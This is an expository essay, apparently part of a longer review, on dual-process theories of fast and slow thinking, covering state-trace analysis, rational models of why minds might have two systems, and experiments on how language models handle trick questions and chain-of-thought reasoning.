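In *Dimensions in data*, Newell and Dunn (2008) urged psychologists to adopt state-trace analysis, a method Donald Bamber introduced in 1979. In its usual form, the method assumes only that more of the underlying quantity never makes performance worse on either task. Accuracy does not have to rise in proportion to that quantity.

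A researcher picks two measures, such as accuracy on familiar problems and accuracy on novel ones, and plots them against each other. Each condition of the experiment becomes one point, so if people solve both kinds of problem under a heavy memory load, a light load and no load, the plot has three points.

| Condition | Familiar problems | Novel problems |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | 60% | 40% |
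| Light load | 75% | 55% |
| No load | 90% | 80% |

Each point is higher and further to the right than the one before, so a single rising curve passes through all three. One underlying quantity, perhaps the amount of attention available, is enough to explain them. Going from a heavy load to a light one raises scores by 15 points on both kinds of problem, while removing the light load raises them by 15 on familiar problems and 25 on novel ones. In a state-trace plot, this uneven gain only means that the curve gets steeper, though a conventional analysis might treat it as a sign of a second process.

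Now suppose another experiment gives the points (75, 70) and (80, 55). If one quantity drove both accuracies, the second condition would have to involve more of it, because accuracy on familiar problems rose from 75 to 80. Accuracy on novel problems should then have stayed the same or risen, but it fell from 70 to 55. No rising curve passes through both points, so at least two quantities must have changed. For example, people in the second condition might have had more practice but less time.

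Measurements vary by chance. With only 20 problems of each kind, one lucky answer raises measured accuracy by 5 percentage points. Researchers therefore fit the rising curve that comes closest to the plotted points and test whether the points lie further from it than chance would explain.

The assumption that more of the quantity never lowers a score can also fail. Ashby and Bamber show that changing one parameter, how a person divides attention among an object's features, can produce a curve that rises and then falls. Someone could similarly go from (75, 70) to (80, 55) by shifting attention from novel problems to familiar ones, without a second quantity.

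Even a sound finding of two quantities does not establish two systems. Ashby and Bamber illustrate this with a cannonball. If v is its upward speed on leaving the cannon, u its horizontal speed and g the acceleration due to gravity, then without air resistance:

maximum height = v² / 2g
time in the air = 2v / g
distance = 2uv / g

A cannonball's maximum height and flight time depend only on v, its vertical launch speed. Plotted against each other, they form a single rising curve, whatever the amount of gunpowder or the angle of the cannon. Plotting distance as well shows that a second quantity, horizontal speed, also varies. A researcher who picks the wrong pair of measures can therefore see only one varying quantity when there are two.

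Finding both quantities still doesn't settle how many processes there are. One observer could say that Newton's laws explain the whole flight, so it is one process. Another could count two, because the powder sets the speed and the angle of the barrel sets the direction. A third could also count two, but divide the flight into vertical and horizontal motion.

Yeates and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a small neural network that learned sequences of left and right signals. The third signal in each group of three was the same as the first in one task and the opposite of the first in the other. They expected networks trained with learning rates of 0.15 and 0.4 to follow one curve, but they got two, although only the learning rate had changed and most psychologists would call the network a single system. When they repeated the experiment with a simpler network, with one layer of adjustable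 connections and no feedback loop, both learning rates gave the same curve.

### What the tests settled in people

Stephens and colleagues applied state-trace analysis to experiments that Evans and Stanovich had cited as evidence for two types of thinking. They ran 16 tests on data from nine papers, covering memory load, time pressure and differences in ability. Most of the papers did not report how much participants' scores varied, so Stephens and colleagues tried several standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, six tests pointed to more than one underlying quantity, but none did with 0.20 or 0.30. Comparable experiments had average standard deviations between 0.15 and 0.25, so 0.10 seems low.

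The results of the time-pressure experiment that Evans and Stanovich used to support their case lay very close to a single rising curve. But the experiment had only four conditions, so the test had little chance of detecting a second quantity. The re-analysis removes much of the support for two types of thinking without showing that there is only one. In their reply to a critic, *State-trace analysis — Misrepresented and misunderstood*, Stephens and colleagues deny that the method is the "final arbiter" between theories.

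Some new experiments have also favoured a single quantity. *The dimensionality of perceptual category learning* (Newell, Dunn and Kalish, 2010) re-examined a study in which people learned to sort images under a memory load. The original data seemed to require two quantities, but three modified replications pointed to one. *The dimensionality of reasoning* (Hayes, Stephens and colleagues, 2018) concluded from three experiments that a single process can explain judgements of both what follows logically and what is likely.

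Another approach is to specify how a single process might work and test whether it predicts what people do. Forst and Glöckner gave 128 people 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice, four experts predicted whether each stock would do well, and participants could see how often each expert had been right before. The researchers told one group to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other to reflect and take their time.

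The single process was a constraint-satisfaction model, a small network with a node for each expert and each stock. An expert's node and a stock's node strengthen each other if the expert's prediction for that stock is favourable, and weaken each other if it is unfavourable. The two stocks' nodes also weaken each other. The program updates all the nodes repeatedly until the network settles, then chooses the stock with the more active node. The network takes more rounds to settle when predictions conflict, so the model predicts slower decisions in those cases. It also predicts confidence from the difference in activity between the two stocks' nodes. Forst and Glöckner compared the model with three step-by-step strategies, such as following the best expert who favours one stock over the other.

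Participants told to deliberate took 9.2 seconds per choice on average, against 5.6 for those told to decide intuitively, and made the statistically better choice 91 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent. But the constraint-satisfaction model best explained the choices, times and confidence of most people in both groups, and of 59 per cent of participants overall. Its predictions of times and confidence were better for the deliberate group, though they should have been worse if that group had switched to step-by-step reasoning.

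This is good evidence that one mechanism can produce both quick and careful decisions, but weaker evidence that the two groups used the same strategies. The model was the best fit for 63 per cent of the intuitive group and 54 per cent of the deliberate group, while 24 and 33 per cent respectively used a step-by-step weighted sum. These differences could easily be due to chance, but Forst and Glöckner had planned the sample to detect a medium-sized shift in strategy, so they might have missed a smaller one. The intuitive group could also have deliberated during those 5.6 seconds. Participants could see all the information at once, and Forst and Glöckner accept that tasks requiring a sequence of steps may engage something different.

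None of this settles the dispute among psychologists. Dewey suggests asking whether extra mental resources switch on all at once when people start to deliberate, or increase gradually. A sudden change would give a natural boundary between two types of thinking, provided the two also differed in other interesting ways. Dewey suspects that behaviour alone may not reveal which happens and researchers will need to look inside the brain.

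### What researchers can do with AI systems

Researchers can look inside an AI system much more easily than a human brain, at least if they have the trained network and not just access to a commercial chatbot. They can also control how much it thinks. In human experiments, no deadline is short enough to prove that a participant did not deliberate. A standard language model performs a fixed sequence of computations in each forward pass. If a researcher makes it answer the bat-and-ball question with a single token, it cannot write out its reasoning first. It may still take several steps inside the forward pass, so the single-token limit rules out a chain of thought but not every process that someone might call deliberation.

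Exact replay solves another problem with the two-response procedure. A person who has given a first answer may stick to it or become suspicious when the question is repeated. With a model, researchers can run two identical copies from the same point, making one answer at once and letting the other reason first, so that neither answer affects the other. Repeating this at dozens of effort settings gives a state-trace plot far more points than most human experiments provide. With so much data, even a trivial departure from a single curve will be statistically significant, so researchers also need to check how large the departure is.

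Removing parts of a neural network allows a more direct test of separate systems. Ashby and Bamber propose that a model of two tasks has a single system if every parameter change that affects one task also affects the other, and several systems if some changes affect only one task. Researchers can switch off part of a network, measure its quick and considered answers, restore the part, and try another. Since a single system can also produce a double dissociation, they should check that the same parts matter across many kinds of problem, and that removing random parts of the same size does not have the same effect.

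Yeates and colleagues had this kind of control over their sequence-learning networks. They could run 128 copies, change only the learning rate, and then remove connections to find out why there were two curves. But the simpler network lacked both the feedback loop and the extra layer of learning, so the comparison does not show which was responsible.

Researchers can test why a division exists by changing how a model is trained. If a language model makes human errors because it learned them from human text, a similar model trained without examples of those errors should make fewer of them. If the division is a good solution to a general problem, it should also appear in systems that never learned from human reasoning. Researchers cannot make the same comparison in humans, because they cannot raise a person without exposure to other people's reasoning. But retraining a large model is expensive,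 so they will usually have to run these tests on small models, which may not behave like the most capable systems.

The table lists the predictions that follow from each argument about transfer. Those from the non-transfer argument are the weakest, because its conclusion is only that humans are a poor guide to AI. Finding one AI system with a human-like division would not refute the argument, but the argument would be much weaker if results from humans kept predicting how new kinds of AI behave.

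| | Non-transfer argument | Default-extension argument | Convergence claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Errors depend on the system's own training and limits, and need not resemble human ones | Quick answers contain human-like errors, and thinking longer corrects many of them | Quick answers are less reliable on unfamiliar problems, but the particular errors may not be human ones |
| Effort | Problems that take people longer need not take AI longer | AI thinks longest about the problems that people find hard | AI thinks longest where extra thinking helps it most, whether or not people find the problem hard |
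| Internals | There may be one process, or several that do not match Type 1 and Type 2 | Some parts matter mainly for quick answers and others mainly for considered ones | A similar separation appears even in systems that never learned from human text |
| Design | Copying the human division has no special advantage | Systems with a fast and a slow part modelled on people generally work well | Designers and training methods that do not copy people still arrive at a fast and a slow part |

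## Mathematical accounts of why a mind would have two systems

Whether future AI will divide its thinking depends partly on why humans do, if they do. Many mathematical models of fast and slow thinking cannot help with that, because their designers build in two systems from the start. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, provide a clear example from economics. In their model, a deliberate system controls a choice with probability α and always picks the best option. The rest of the time an automatic system picks at random, favouring options with a higher weight w, which might reflect how familiar or eye-catching they are:

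chance of choosing x = (1 − α) × w(x) / W + α × B(x)

Here W is the total weight of all the options, and B(x) is 1 if x is the best option and 0 otherwise. Suppose a shopper sees two kettles on a website. The worse one is at the top of the page and has a weight of 3, and the better one has a weight of 1. If α is 0.4, the shopper buys the better kettle with probability 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.4, or 55 per cent.

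The model fitted data on choices between earlier and later rewards better than several standard economic models. But as Masatlioglu and Vu note, the same equation describes someone who sometimes remembers which option is best and otherwise makes a weighted random choice. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the chooser has two systems, and it doesn't explain why a chooser would have them.

A mathematical model of the division between fast and slow thinking is more useful for predicting AI if it derives the division as a good solution to a problem, because any AI system that faces the same problem has the same reason to divide its thinking.

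### Thinking under human limits

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces human intelligence to limits of time, computation and communication. Even a long life gives a person less than a million hours to learn. Each person has one brain with a fixed capacity. People have to talk and teach because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

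Machines can escape all of these limits to some extent. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on more than 400 billion tokens, and Griffiths calculates that someone speaking 150 words a minute without a break would need over 5,000 years to produce that much. Developers can also add processors when a problem is hard and copy what one system has learned directly into another.

Of the three limits, fixed computation is most relevant to fast and slow thinking. People break large problems into subgoals to make them manageable, and early AI researchers built programs that did the same. Griffiths argues that subgoals are a response to limited computation, not a necessary part of intelligence. Computers have found the shortest solution to every position of the Rubik's cube, and none takes more than 20 moves. But these solutions have little structure, and storing them takes a huge table. The fastest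 human solvers work towards subgoals such as completing one side. They need around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet.

In Griffiths's view, a system with enough computation could plan all the way to its final goal and would not need subgoals. For many problems, though, no machine will ever have enough. In a game with 30 legal moves per turn, looking 40 turns ahead would mean examining about 10⁵⁹ positions. Machines have looser limits than people, but they still have to be selective about what they compute.

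Griffiths expresses this decision with a formula from AI research on metareasoning. A reasoner should choose the computation c that gives the highest value of:

(expected payoff of the action that looks best after computation c) − cost(c)

Suppose a person will win a dollar for the right answer to the bat-and-ball question. They think their first answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and that checking it would raise this to 95 per cent. The check adds 35 cents to their expected winnings, so it is worth making only if they would do that work for less than 35 cents. If the prize were 10 cents, the check would add only 3.5 cents. Someone who skips the check and gets the question wrong may therefore still have chosen the right amount of effort.

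Psychologists tend to see people as error-prone, while computer scientists admire how much they can do. According to Griffiths, both impressions come from people's limited resources, which force them to take shortcuts and also to become good at choosing which ones to use.

The formula applies to AI wherever computation costs money or delays an answer. But Griffiths expects a close resemblance to humans only in machines that face all three limits together. One example is a space probe, which has to act alone, save power and wait a long time for messages from Earth. A language model in a data centre is in a different position, since each token costs money but its developers can run thousands of copies. We should expect it to economise on thinking, though not necessarily in the way people do.

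The formula doesn't imply two systems either, since the best amount of thinking might be two seconds for one problem, five for another and nine for a third. It is also very hard to apply exactly, because a reasoner could easily spend more effort working out the ideal amount of thought for each question than answering it.

### Why two systems and not 93

*When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (Milli, Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) proposes that a mind could get around this difficulty by keeping a small set of systems that do different amounts of computation. It would then only have to decide which one to use. Dual-process theories describe the case with two systems.

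*A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories* (2021) examines why a mind would have two systems rather than one or many. Having more systems lets a mind match its effort more closely to each problem, but it also makes choosing between them slower and harder. The best number of systems balances these effects.

Milli and colleagues looked for the best number of systems for making a single decision between two alternatives and for planning a series of actions with uncertain results. In both settings, the answer depended on how much the problems varied and how much effort it took to choose a system. Where two systems were best, one was fast and the other was slower but more accurate. According to the later article, the fast system in such a pair may not deliberate at all, and a plausible range of conditions favours this arrangement.

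An invented example makes the conditions easier to see. Half of the problems a mind faces are easy and half are hard, and each right answer is worth 1 point. The fast system costs nothing and gets 95 per cent of the easy problems and 50 per cent of the hard ones right. The slow system gets 95 per cent of both kinds right but costs c points each time the mind uses it. If the mind has both, it pays k points per problem to choose between them, then sends easy problems to the fast system and hard ones to the slow one. The average scores are:

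fast system alone = (0.95 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.725
slow system alone = 0.95 − c
both systems = 0.95 − c/2 − k

Having both systems beats having only the slow one if k, the penalty for choosing between them, is less than c/2. This is because choosing avoids the slow system's penalty, c, on half the problems. Having both must also beat having only the fast system, which requires c/2 + k to be less than 0.225. The table shows the scores when k is 0.02.

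| Cost of slow system (c) | Fast alone | Slow alone | Both | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.920 | slow alone |
| 0.10 | 0.725 | 0.850 | 0.880 | both |
| 0.30 | 0.725 | 0.650 | 0.780 | both |
| 0.45 | 0.725 | 0.500 | 0.705 | fast alone |

Two systems are best when c is between 0.04 and 0.41. Below that range, the mind may as well think hard about everything, and above it, deliberation is never worthwhile. The mix of problems also matters, because a mind that met only easy problems, or only hard ones, would have no need to choose between systems.

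The example so far assumes that the mind can always recognise a hard problem, but the bat-and-ball question shows that people can't always do so. Suppose the mind sorts one in ten problems of each kind wrongly. Some easy problems now go to the slow system, but just as many hard ones go to the fast system, so the mind uses the slow system as often as before. The hard problems that get a quick answer lower the average score by 0.0225. If c is 0.10, two systems are now worth having only if k is below 0.0275, down from 0.05.

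A similar calculation shows why the best number of systems might be small. Suppose problems vary evenly in how much effort they need, from almost none up to 0.10 units. A mind with one system has to use 0.10 units on every problem. With two systems, it can use 0.05 on half the problems and 0.10 on the rest, an average of 0.075. Three evenly spaced systems bring the average down to 0.067, and four to 0.0625. If every system after the first adds 0.01 units to the effort of choosing between them, the totals for one to four systems are 0.100, 0.085, 0.087 and 0.093, so two is the best number. If each extra system adds only 0.001, the best number is seven.

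An AI system that needs little computation to choose how much effort to use might therefore do better with many levels of effort than with two. Some commercial models already adjust how long they think. On this account, a future machine with a smooth range of effort could be solving the same problem as the human mind, but in a different way because it needs less computation to choose.

The division also depends on the penalty for using computation. In the first example, if c falls from 0.10 to 0.02 while k stays at 0.02, the slow system alone becomes the best design. Better computers wouldn't necessarily end the division, though, because choosing between the systems also takes computation, so k might fall with c. If both fell to a fifth of their starting values, k would be 0.004, below the new limit of 0.01, and two systems would still be best. Better computers would remove the reason for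 a fast system only if k rose relative to c. That might happen with problems that look easy but aren't, because recognizing their difficulty reliably may require working through most of the solution.

Costs also matter only relative to what is at stake. A fraction of a cent is trivial when a model reviews one contract, but a search engine that answers billions of queries may benefit from a fast system long after computation has become cheap by today's standards. People may respond to cheaper computation by giving machines harder problems, which would push c back up.

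Even where two systems are best, the theory does not give enough support for structural transfer, because its systems need to differ only in how much computation they do. People who drew one ball from a bag and people who drew 25 from the same bag would count as using two systems, although they all followed the same method. Milli and colleagues give a good reason to expect separate levels of effort, but these might or might not come from separate mechanisms.

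### Habits as a short description of behaviour

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, derive the division from generalisation, the ability to use past learning in new situations. They start from the minimum description length principle, which recommends the model M that makes this total as small as possible for a set of data D:

L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to describe the model's errors on the data. For example, a bus timetable can be described as "every ten minutes, except that the 8:40 leaves at 8:45", which is shorter than a list of every departure. A simpler rule would need more exceptions, while a rule that covered every irregularity would be as long as the list. Compact rules also tend to predict new cases better, because they leave out chance details of the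 old ones.

Moskovitz and colleagues treat an agent's own behaviour as the data. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. A second policy, π0, is a simple default that plays the part of the timetable rule. The agent learns both together by maximising:

E[R] − λ[L(π0) + L(π|π0)]

E[R] is the agent's expected reward when it follows π. L(π0) is the complexity of the default, and L(π|π0) measures how far the agent's actual behaviour departs from it. The number λ sets how much reward is worth giving up for a shorter description.

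The departure term is a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the default and the actual policy both give "turn left" a probability of 90 per cent and "turn right" 10 per cent, the divergence is zero. If the actual policy reverses those figures because today's destination is on the right, the divergence is:

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) ≈ 2.5 bits

So the agent uses no bits to follow its habit and about two and a half bits to override it, and overriding is worthwhile only if it brings in enough reward.

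Moskovitz and colleagues built the two policies as neural networks with the same inputs, number of units and pattern of connections. At each time step, the default network outputs a probability for every action. The control network revises these probabilities, and the agent acts on the result. To keep the default network simple, the researchers added random noise to its connections and rewarded it during training for working with more noise. A noisy connection can carry less information, so the default network retains only what takes little information to store.

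In one simulation, a cue showed the agent which of two goals on a grid it had to reach. One goal came up more often during training. The control network learned to use the cue, while the default network learned to ignore it. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent headed for the more common goal whatever the cue showed. People with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex make a similar mistake and often end up at a familiar place when asked to go to a new one.

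Another simulation used the Stroop task, in which people see a colour name printed in ink of the same or a different colour. People read the word easily but are slow to name the ink when the two conflict, as when "red" is printed in blue. After training, the default network responded only to the word, regardless of the ink or the instruction. The two networks' outputs differed most when the agent had to name a conflicting ink colour, which was also when it responded most slowly. Given a choice, the agent preferred sets of trials with fewer conflicts, as people do.

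Removing the default network instead made an agent give up a habit more readily. In this further simulation, the agent earned rewards for a particular action until the researchers made the rewards independent of what it did. With the network intact, the longer the original training lasted, the longer the agent kept repeating the action.

All of this came from one objective and two networks that began with the same design. In earlier work on default policies, researchers chose by hand what information to hide from the default, but here the default learned what to ignore. The result is promising for the convergence claim because it shows how fast and slow roles can develop in an artificial system trained on neither human text nor human errors.

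But Moskovitz and colleagues built the division into the agent by supplying both networks and an objective that treated each separately, so only the networks' roles emerged. Their theory also doesn't favour two networks over any other number, and they suggest that a later version could stack several, each simpler than the one above it. In their tests of generalisation, agents with the description-length penalties learned new tasks faster than agents without them. This shows that compression helped, but a single network with a complexity penalty might have gained as much.

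The two networks did not always take distinct roles. In a two-stage gambling task, the control network could learn to plan through both stages while the default network learned to repeat whatever choice had just been rewarded. This clean split appeared only with certain weights on the terms of the objective. In most of the settings that Moskovitz and colleagues tried, behaviour was a mixture of the two strategies. They count this in the theory's favour because people also show a mixture, but it means that a system built from two networks need not divide its work sharply.

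It is also debatable whether the control network deliberates. Both networks produce an output at every time step, so the control network doesn't work by computing for longer. Evans and Stanovich treat imagining a situation that one doesn't believe to be real as a defining feature of Type 2 processing, and following a cue or naming an ink colour doesn't require this. Moskovitz and colleagues argue that habits, automatic responses and intuitive judgements have a common explanation, and point out that all three involve similar brain circuits. They also reproduced a shortcut in which people choose by a single attribute, but they did not simulate the multi-step reasoning that a language model writes out in a chain of thought.

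Even so, the theory of Moskovitz and colleagues gives the best reason to expect some kind of division in future AI. It holds that a simple default is useful because simple behaviour carries over to new tasks, which would be true even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Milli and colleagues derive two systems from the computation that thinking requires, so their case weakens if thinking comes to require little computation but choosing between systems still requires a lot. Researchers could test the two accounts by training agents with no penalty for computation and checking whether a simple default still helps them to learn.

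### Why shared representations force one task at a time

People can walk and talk at once, but they can't do a calculation while planning a shopping list. Psychologists traditionally explain this by supposing that the mind has a central controller that can handle only one demanding task at a time, much as early computers had a single processor. In *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, Musslick and Cohen argue instead that tasks interfere when they need the same internal representations for different purposes, and that control prevents this interference by making people do such tasks in turn.

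*On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, by Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, discusses a 1975 experiment by Shaffer that illustrates the idea. With a little practice, participants could repeat spoken words aloud while typing a text they were reading. But even after a great deal of practice, they found it virtually impossible to type the spoken words while reading the text aloud. Both combinations used the ears, eyes, voice and hands. In the easy one, though, repeating words mainly needs their sounds, and copying text mainly needs its spelling. In the hard one, each task needs both the sounds and the spellings of a different set of words.

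This counts against a common explanation that slow thinking goes step by step because working memory is small. Musslick and colleagues point out that estimates of working memory range from two items to seven, while people can usually manage only one controlled task at a time. They also find it odd that a brain with billions of neurons would have such a severe limit unless it gained something in return.

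A mind learns faster when its tasks share knowledge. A child who has learned to spell can use the same knowledge to write, type and solve crosswords. With separate knowledge for each task, the child could do the tasks at the same time but would have to learn everything several times. Musslick and Cohen suggest that the early benefit of learning a task quickly often outweighs the later benefit of being able to do it alongside others. When people practise two tasks together, the brain's representations of them gradually separate, and the delay from doing both can shrink or disappear. That would explain how a slow, controlled skill becomes automatic.

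Artificial networks face the same trade-off, and developers often train one network on many tasks so that what it learns on one helps with others. A future network might therefore have good reason to handle demanding tasks one at a time, however cheap computation becomes. Unlike a human brain, though, the network can be copied, so one copy could take dictation while another reads aloud. The system as a whole might then work in parallel even if each copy works serially.

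Musslick and Cohen explain why controlled thinking is serial, which is typical of Type 2 processing but not part of its definition. They also treat control as a matter of degree. Two tasks can overlap a lot or a little, and a representation that controls one task may need to be controlled in another. If any of this account carries over to AI systems, it is more likely to be a gradual scale from controlled to automatic than a boundary between two types.

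### A claim of computational necessity

In *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, a master's thesis in logic at the University of Amsterdam, Riedmiller (2025) goes further than any of these accounts by arguing that intelligence of any kind requires two types of process. Riedmiller identifies System 1 with neural networks and System 2 with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. The argument is based on complexity theory, the mathematical study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size.

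The thesis compares how much computation different methods need on problems such as set cover. Suppose a charity wants to serve six villages from as few depots as possible. Depot A would reach villages 1, 2, 3 and 4, depot B would reach 1, 2 and 5, and depot C would reach 3, 4 and 6. A greedy method starts with A, which reaches the most villages, and then has to add both B and C to reach villages 5 and 6. An exact method checks every combination and finds that B and C are enough. With 30 possible depots, there are over a billion combinations to check, while the greedy method needs at most 465 checks of a single depot's coverage.

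The example gives any reasoner, human or not, a reason to have a quick approximate method as well as a slow exact one. One method doesn't have to be neural and the other symbolic, because an ordinary program can run both methods for placing depots by following explicit rules. The trade-off between speed and accuracy comes from the problem, and designers can respond to it with two architectures, two programs on one computer or a single program that improves its answer until it runs out of time.

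The argument is weakest where it identifies neural networks with System 1. Riedmiller supports this step by observing that language models systematically fail at formal reasoning, and imagines an assistant that adds small numbers correctly but gives 66 for 6 + 58. The observation quickly became outdated, since language models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

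Riedmiller could reply that these models write long chains of thought and sometimes use proof-checking software, and that this is the System 2 component the thesis calls for. The reply is convincing for the software, which is a separate symbolic system. It is less convincing for a chain of thought, which the same neural network writes and reads one forward pass at a time. If a chain of thought counts as System 2, a neural network can supply both systems, and future machines need not have a symbolic part.

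## Experiments on errors, from trick questions to tasks where reflection hurts

Between 2018 and 2023, OpenAI's language models went from misunderstanding trick questions, to falling for them more often than people do, to answering most of them correctly. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, documented the change by giving 200 newly written questions, 50 of each of four kinds, to a series of these models and to 455 people.

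| Kind | Example | Tempting answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A potato and a camera cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more. What does the camera cost? | 40 cents | 20 cents |
| Rate | Seven people tailor seven jackets in seven hours. How long do four people need for four jackets? | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| Doubling | A bat colony doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days. When was the cave half full? | day 30 | day 59 |
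| False assumption | Which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid? | Gaudí | The church is in Barcelona |

The 150 arithmetic puzzles are modeled on the cognitive reflection test, which psychologists use to find out whether people check a tempting answer before giving it. The next table gives the results.

| | Correct | Tempting error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
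| GPT-3 (a late version) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

A model apparently has to be fairly capable before it makes the tempting error that people make. The smallest models rarely made it because they could rarely parse the question. GPT-1 answered one puzzle with "a lot". Tempting errors made up less than 5 per cent of answers from the early models, 21 per cent from a mid-sized GPT-3 and 70 to 90 per cent from the largest versions.

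Writing a chain of thought removed the tempting error more reliably than it produced the right answer. When the researchers told GPT-3 to use algebra, tempting errors fell by 51 percentage points but correct answers rose by only 23, because the model often set up the algebra badly or made a small mistake. The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working unprompted. When the researchers demanded the shortest possible answer, GPT-4 still got 88 per cent right, and GPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. By 2023, a model could avoid most of these traps without writing out its working.

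### Better intuition or remembered puzzles

Hagendorff and colleagues compare the newer models to people with well-developed intuitions, who see the right answer without working it out. They also accept another explanation, that the models had met many similar puzzles in training. Both explanations describe something like Type 1 processing, since a person who has practised a puzzle until the answer comes automatically also relies on stored patterns. However, the two explanations lead to different predictions about unfamiliar questions.

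New wording makes it unlikely that a model had stored the exact answers, but one formula solves every puzzle of a given kind. Subtracting the stated difference from the total and halving the result solves the price puzzles, and subtracting one from the total time solves the doubling puzzles. GPT-3 learned these formulas quickly when the researchers put solved examples in the prompt. Two examples raised its accuracy on the rate puzzles from 2 to 92 per cent, and seven raised it from 12 to 92 per cent on the doubling puzzles. The price puzzles took about 30 examples, which raised accuracy from zero to 78 per cent. A modest number of such puzzles in ChatGPT's training data could therefore explain much of the improvement.

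The questions with false assumptions are harder to explain this way, because no formula covers them. GPT-3 fell for 72 per cent of them and people for 64 per cent, while ChatGPT with GPT-4 spotted the mistake in 88 per cent, mostly without a chain of thought. Training may have taught the newer models to look for errors in questions generally, which would be a real improvement in their quick answers.

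A better test changes a familiar puzzle so that the remembered method gives the wrong answer. For example, the puzzle might say that the potato and the camera cost $1.40 together and that the potato costs $1, rather than $1 more than the camera. The camera then costs 40 cents, but a model that applies the usual formula will answer 20 cents. That mistake comes from being too clever, the opposite of the error the original puzzle was meant to provoke.

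Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. One question gave the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1, two reasoning models, became less accurate as they reasoned longer. Their chains of thought often started from the resemblance to a known paradox, then applied its complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added irrelevant puzzles, apparently because these made the paradox harder to recognise. So a model can rely on memory in a long chain of thought as well as in a quick answer.

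Novel items can also show where a quick answer depends on memory. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* reports a preliminary test in which six recent models counted the letters in words. Accuracy was 80.3 per cent without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with a high effort setting. Most of the gain came from invented words, whose letter counts no model could have memorised. This fits Evans and Stanovich's prediction that Type 2 processing matters most on unfamiliar problems.

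But reasoning does not help with every task that involves individual letters. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of such tasks, turning on thinking mode made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks it already did well, and made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes.

### When people do better without reflecting

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether writing out its reasoning makes a model worse at the same tasks on which reflection makes people worse. That would be more surprising than a model solving more algebra problems when it can write out the algebra. They used six tasks from the psychological literature and expected a chain of thought to hurt only where the cause of the human failure also applied to models, which they judged to be true of three tasks. The table gives results for one model, GPT-4o.

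| Task | Why reflection hurts people | Answering directly | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning an artificial grammar | They look for a definite rule in statistical patterns | 94% correct | 63% correct |
| Recognising a face | Words describe faces poorly | 64% correct | 51% correct |
| Learning labels with exceptions | They settle on a simple rule | 2.9 rounds to learn | 12.5 rounds to learn |
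| Spotting a contradiction | They have just explained it away | 53% correct | 94% correct |
| Judging the water level in tilted cups | They do better by imagining the movement | 38% correct | 40% correct |
| Choosing the best of four flats | They can't remember all the details | 80% correct | 87% correct |

In the grammar task, the model sees strings of letters that follow hidden rules and judges whether new strings follow them too. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o explore several lines of reasoning, but accuracy rose only to 65 per cent. Their largest reported drop, 36 points, is less informative because it compares two different models, GPT-4o answering directly and the reasoning model o1-preview, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

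All six models tested on the face task did worse with a chain of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 98 to 95 per cent, while Claude 3 Opus fell from 44 to 30. Two of the models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, often because they answered that all the pictures showed the same person. Their small declines therefore add little evidence that a chain of thought hurts performance.

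The task with exceptions gives the closest match to the human error. A model had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, but each vehicle also had a unique colour, so a model could get every label right by remembering the colours. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o got stuck at about eight out of ten, the score it would get from that feature alone. The procedures differed slightly, since people in the original experiment explained each label after the feedback, while the models reasoned before each guess.

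In the other three tasks, people and models have different limits. In the original experiment on flats, people saw 48 statements for one second each, and those who then did an unrelated task chose better than those who deliberated from memory. The models had every statement in front of them, so deliberating meant adding up the good and bad points. When one flat was clearly the best, deliberating raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 81 to 95 per cent. In the cup task, the models had no experience of pouring or tilting to draw on, and a chain of thought made no significant difference to any of them.

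Liu and colleagues' explanation is sensible, but they had some freedom to fit it to the results. They attribute the gains on contradictions partly to the models' poor direct answers, which were often close to guessing and so had little room to get worse. Nobody could have known how poor those answers were before testing the models. On a conference poster, they gave another reason, that the models had logical expertise the human participants lacked. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gave the best direct answers, did get worse with a chain of thought on two of the three sets of contradictions. Liu and colleagues also concede that the way they adapted the last three tasks may explain why people and models differed on them. The version they published in 2025 describes the effects on those tasks simply as mixed.

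The poster compares 50 of the study's results with 378 from an earlier survey of chain-of-thought prompting. Tasks taken from psychology produced significantly more failures, and larger ones. Human experiments are therefore a useful guide to where written reasoning will hurt a model, at least for models of 2024. This supports some behavioural transfer, even if the experiments don't predict every task correctly.

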